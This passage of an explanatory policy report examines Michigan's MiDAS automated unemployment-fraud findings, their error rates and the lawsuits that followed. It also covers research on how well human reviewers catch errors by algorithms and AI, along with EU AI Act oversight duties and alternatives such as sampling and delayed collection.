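Some mismatches came from the agency's arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging would show them earning $500 every week, so they would seem to have hidden their earnings for eight weeks. The agency's records for one claimant, Khadija Cole, showed wages of $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

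After a finding of fraud, MiDAS sent the claimant a notice demanding repayment of the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's notice demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the state began collecting, first from tax refunds and then from wages. The whole process could run without an official deciding anything. Like the record clubs described earlier, Michigan acted on a person's silence, but it treated that silence as proof of fraud rather than as agreement to buy one record.

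### How often the findings were wrong

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the full review:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

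In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those it reviewed. The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had checked 22,427 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). If all of those were among the 40,195 computer-only cases it eventually reviewed, the state reversed about 75% of the rest.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. They could still owe money after the reversal, but the finding of fraud, which brought the penalty, was wrong.

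### How much did the officials add?

If officials started with flags as unreliable as the computer's own findings, they caught far more than half of the mistakes. The table seems to show only a halved error rate because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, which left out anyone an official had cleared. For example, if officials received 1,000 flags, 850 of them wrong, and upheld all 150 correct ones, a 44% error rate means they made 268 findings, 118 of them wrong. They would then have caught the other 732 mistakes, or 86% of the 850.

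But the same figures could arise even if officials corrected no mistakes. Suppose 90% of findings were wrong when the claimant had never replied and 35% were wrong when the claimant had. If silent claimants made up 91% of the computer-only cases and 16% of the cases with staff involvement, the error rates would be 85% and 44%. Some difference of this kind is likely, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says the cases with staff involvement also involved contact with the claimant. However, a good reviewer tries to reach claimants who haven't replied, so some of this difference may itself be a result of human review.

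It is also unclear how reliably the state sorted the cases. Its count of cases with staff involvement fell from about 30,000 in January 2017 to 28,000 in May and 22,589 in August. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. But the computer log recorded "batch", its label for an automatic step, with changes seconds apart between 8 pm and 1 am.

Even when officials did decide, they often had to apply the same logic trees. The U.S. District Court noted that the trees required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to respond, whether a person or the computer applied them. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the state had re-examined 14,454 cases that had involved staff and reversed 47.5% of them. Wage averaging,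 which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed, accounted for 72% of the reversals. Reversals for other reasons made up only about 13% of the cases reviewed. An official who had to use averages could have followed the rules carefully and still wrongly accused a claimant of fraud.

Agency staff seem to have been good at spotting bad findings when asked to review them. In 2015 the agency withdrew about 8,500 flagged cases that were waiting for an appeal hearing and had its staff examine them. FOX 17 (2015) reports that the staff had reviewed 7,328 and upheld 582, or 8%. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so this rate may not apply to all the findings.

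Before MiDAS, the agency's consultant, CSG, advised it to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because the penalties seemed too harsh. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each of the computer's decisions, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. This would have made agreeing easier than refusing, as with RealPage's rent recommendations. The agency automated the findings despite CSG's recommendation of a human review.

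### Refunds and lawsuits

The University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund. The state's review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-detected mismatches.

In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could claim damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process where state law provides no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). A $20 million settlement followed. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced its final approval in January 2024, more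 than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

Individual officials were harder to hold responsible. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw, a federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and each had received notices months or years before losing any money. The court found that no clearly established law made those notices and appeal procedures inadequate.

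### What experiments show about reviewers

Experiments can avoid Michigan's main problem by assigning people at random to decide with or without a machine's advice. Two influential papers had already raised doubts about human review. In one, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Green argued that a promise of oversight can therefore make a flawed system look acceptable, and that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

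*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how people work with today's far more capable models.

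Simple arithmetic helps explain the pattern. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Then

error rate after review = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

The table uses invented values for a weak reviewer (d = 20%, f = 10%) and a good one (d = 60%, f = 2%).

| System's error rate | After a weak reviewer | After a good reviewer |
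|---|---|---|
| 85% | 69.5% | 34.3% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 2.8% |

Almost any reviewer could improve on a system as bad as MiDAS, but even the good reviewer makes the most accurate system slightly worse. The formula counts every error equally, but an agency doesn't have to. The agency could let reviewers cancel accusations but not add them. Their mistakes would then let some fraud go unpunished without penalising innocent people.

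The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

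In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of these applicants. Some decided alone, some had the fair AI's advice and some had the generic AI's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent it from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair AI to suit those preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

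The participants may have noticed the bias and accepted it. They earned more when the applicants they chose did well, and the generic AI was more accurate in the researchers' own checks (about 91% compared with 84.5%). In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers would accept bias as well as whether they could detect it.

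Two studies from 2025 found that people follow flawed advice in other settings too. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with a simulated AI. People chose applicants of different races equally often when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Despite this training, those whose AI advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those with error-free advice.

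### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias can affect experts as well as beginners. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may have built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

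People may not learn to distrust bad advice. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

Sometimes reviewers have too little time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Even an able, well-trained doctor could not read a medical file in that time. Cigna disputed the report.

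Even a reviewer with enough time needs other information to check the result against. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw only the facts that the generic AI had used, so they could weigh those facts differently but couldn't discover that one was wrong. A Michigan official who had only a claimant's average wage and an unanswered form was in much the same position. Calling the employer would have been more useful than studying the file for another hour.

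According to the EDPS, people may also avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to have been right. A caseworker can blame the computer after approving a false accusation, but not after overruling a correct warning. Some reviewers can't override anything. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

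### When review works

Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have caught computer errors in real cases. They decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse after seeing a computer's estimate of the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made some estimates wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the estimate was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations needed a supervisor's approval.

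The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. This suggests that independent information can matter more than an easy override, though the evidence comes from one office with experienced staff.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on an AI's wrong advice when they had to make their own decision first or wait before seeing the advice. Participants liked these versions least, so an employer that designs its software around staff satisfaction may remove a feature that helps.

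A system can also pass unclear cases to a person. For example, the EDPS says software should alert an official when income records conflict with what a benefit claimant has declared. MiDAS automatically opened a fraud case when it found the same kind of conflict. The EDPS also recommends showing reviewers the system's confidence level and the reasons for its result. In the Michigan cases, this would have revealed that many findings rested on an unanswered questionnaire.

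Sending only unclear cases to people leaves more time for each one. If an official has 40 hours a week and receives 2,400 files, each gets one minute. If the software passes on only the 5% with conflicting records, each gets 20 minutes. The official won't see errors in the other 95%, so someone still has to check a sample of those files.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

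These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 deals with most of the reasons review fails, but mainly by requiring that oversight be possible. It doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, except in some uses of biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their training, as did the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who had been warned and were completely free to override it.

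Article 14 might not apply to a European version of MiDAS. The Act covers systems for granting or reclaiming public benefits, but its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is a fair description of a logic tree. The GDPR's right to human intervention does not exclude such software.

### Alternatives to approving every case

An agency can test a system before using it. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommends also testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm. Michigan could have run MiDAS on 100 old cases that officials had investigated thoroughly. If 85% of its fraud findings were wrong, a random sample of 100 findings would usually have shown an error rate between 78% and 92%. The Joint Research Centre's results also support fixing a system in advance, since removing gender from the AI's inputs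 reduced gender bias but human oversight did not. But testing MiDAS on old cases wouldn't have revealed that thousands of people would never see the new questionnaire.

Checking a random sample after launch can catch problems of that kind. Michigan's auditors looked at 60 fraud findings and found that 46 concerned people who hadn't replied and whom the agency could have tried harder to reach. Those 46 findings involved 22 people, whose penalties averaged $8,400 per person. The audit appeared in April 2016, eight months after the automatic findings had stopped, but the agency could have run a similar check every month at little expense.

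Samples can also expose patterns across cases. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that selected American patients for extra care. The software used past spending to estimate how ill people were, but less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score couldn't have detected this bias. But small samples often miss rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

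Delaying a harmful action gives people time to stop it. Michigan already had a 30-day delay, but it did little for people who didn't know about the accusation. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered a stricter version, according to Associated Press (2017). The state had to stop collecting money from everyone in the disputed group until staff had individually reviewed and confirmed each finding. This protected even claimants who didn't respond. However, money from real fraud becomes harder to recover as time passes. Michigan's figures don't show how much was lost that way, but with 70% of the findings wrong, the delay was probably well worth it.

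Appeals take less work than reviewing every case, but in Michigan they settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The state later reversed most of the findings that nobody had appealed. The notices didn't mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason. Two of the plaintiffs in the federal case appealed late and had their findings overturned. A one-click appeal would help only people who know about the decision. To reach the rest, the agency would have to try another address when mail is returned or a form goes unanswered.

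The agency also had a financial incentive to find fraud. It could collect up to four times the overpayment, and at the time it paid nothing extra for a wrong finding. By early 2015, the debts from its findings had reached a record $56.9 million, according to a memo reprinted with Gerdes's paper. If the agency had owed $500 to each person it wrongly accused, and 85% of findings were wrong, each automatic finding would have cost it an average of $425. A $50 review would then have paid for itself if it prevented about one in eight of the wrong findings.

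There is little direct evidence on whether such payments would make public agencies more careful. The Michigan settlement came too late to influence the people who ran MiDAS, and taxpayers funded it. A payment might have more effect if it came out of the agency's own budget in the year of the mistake, when its managers could still change the rules. It would also have to be automatic, because people who never opened the first letter would not claim it.
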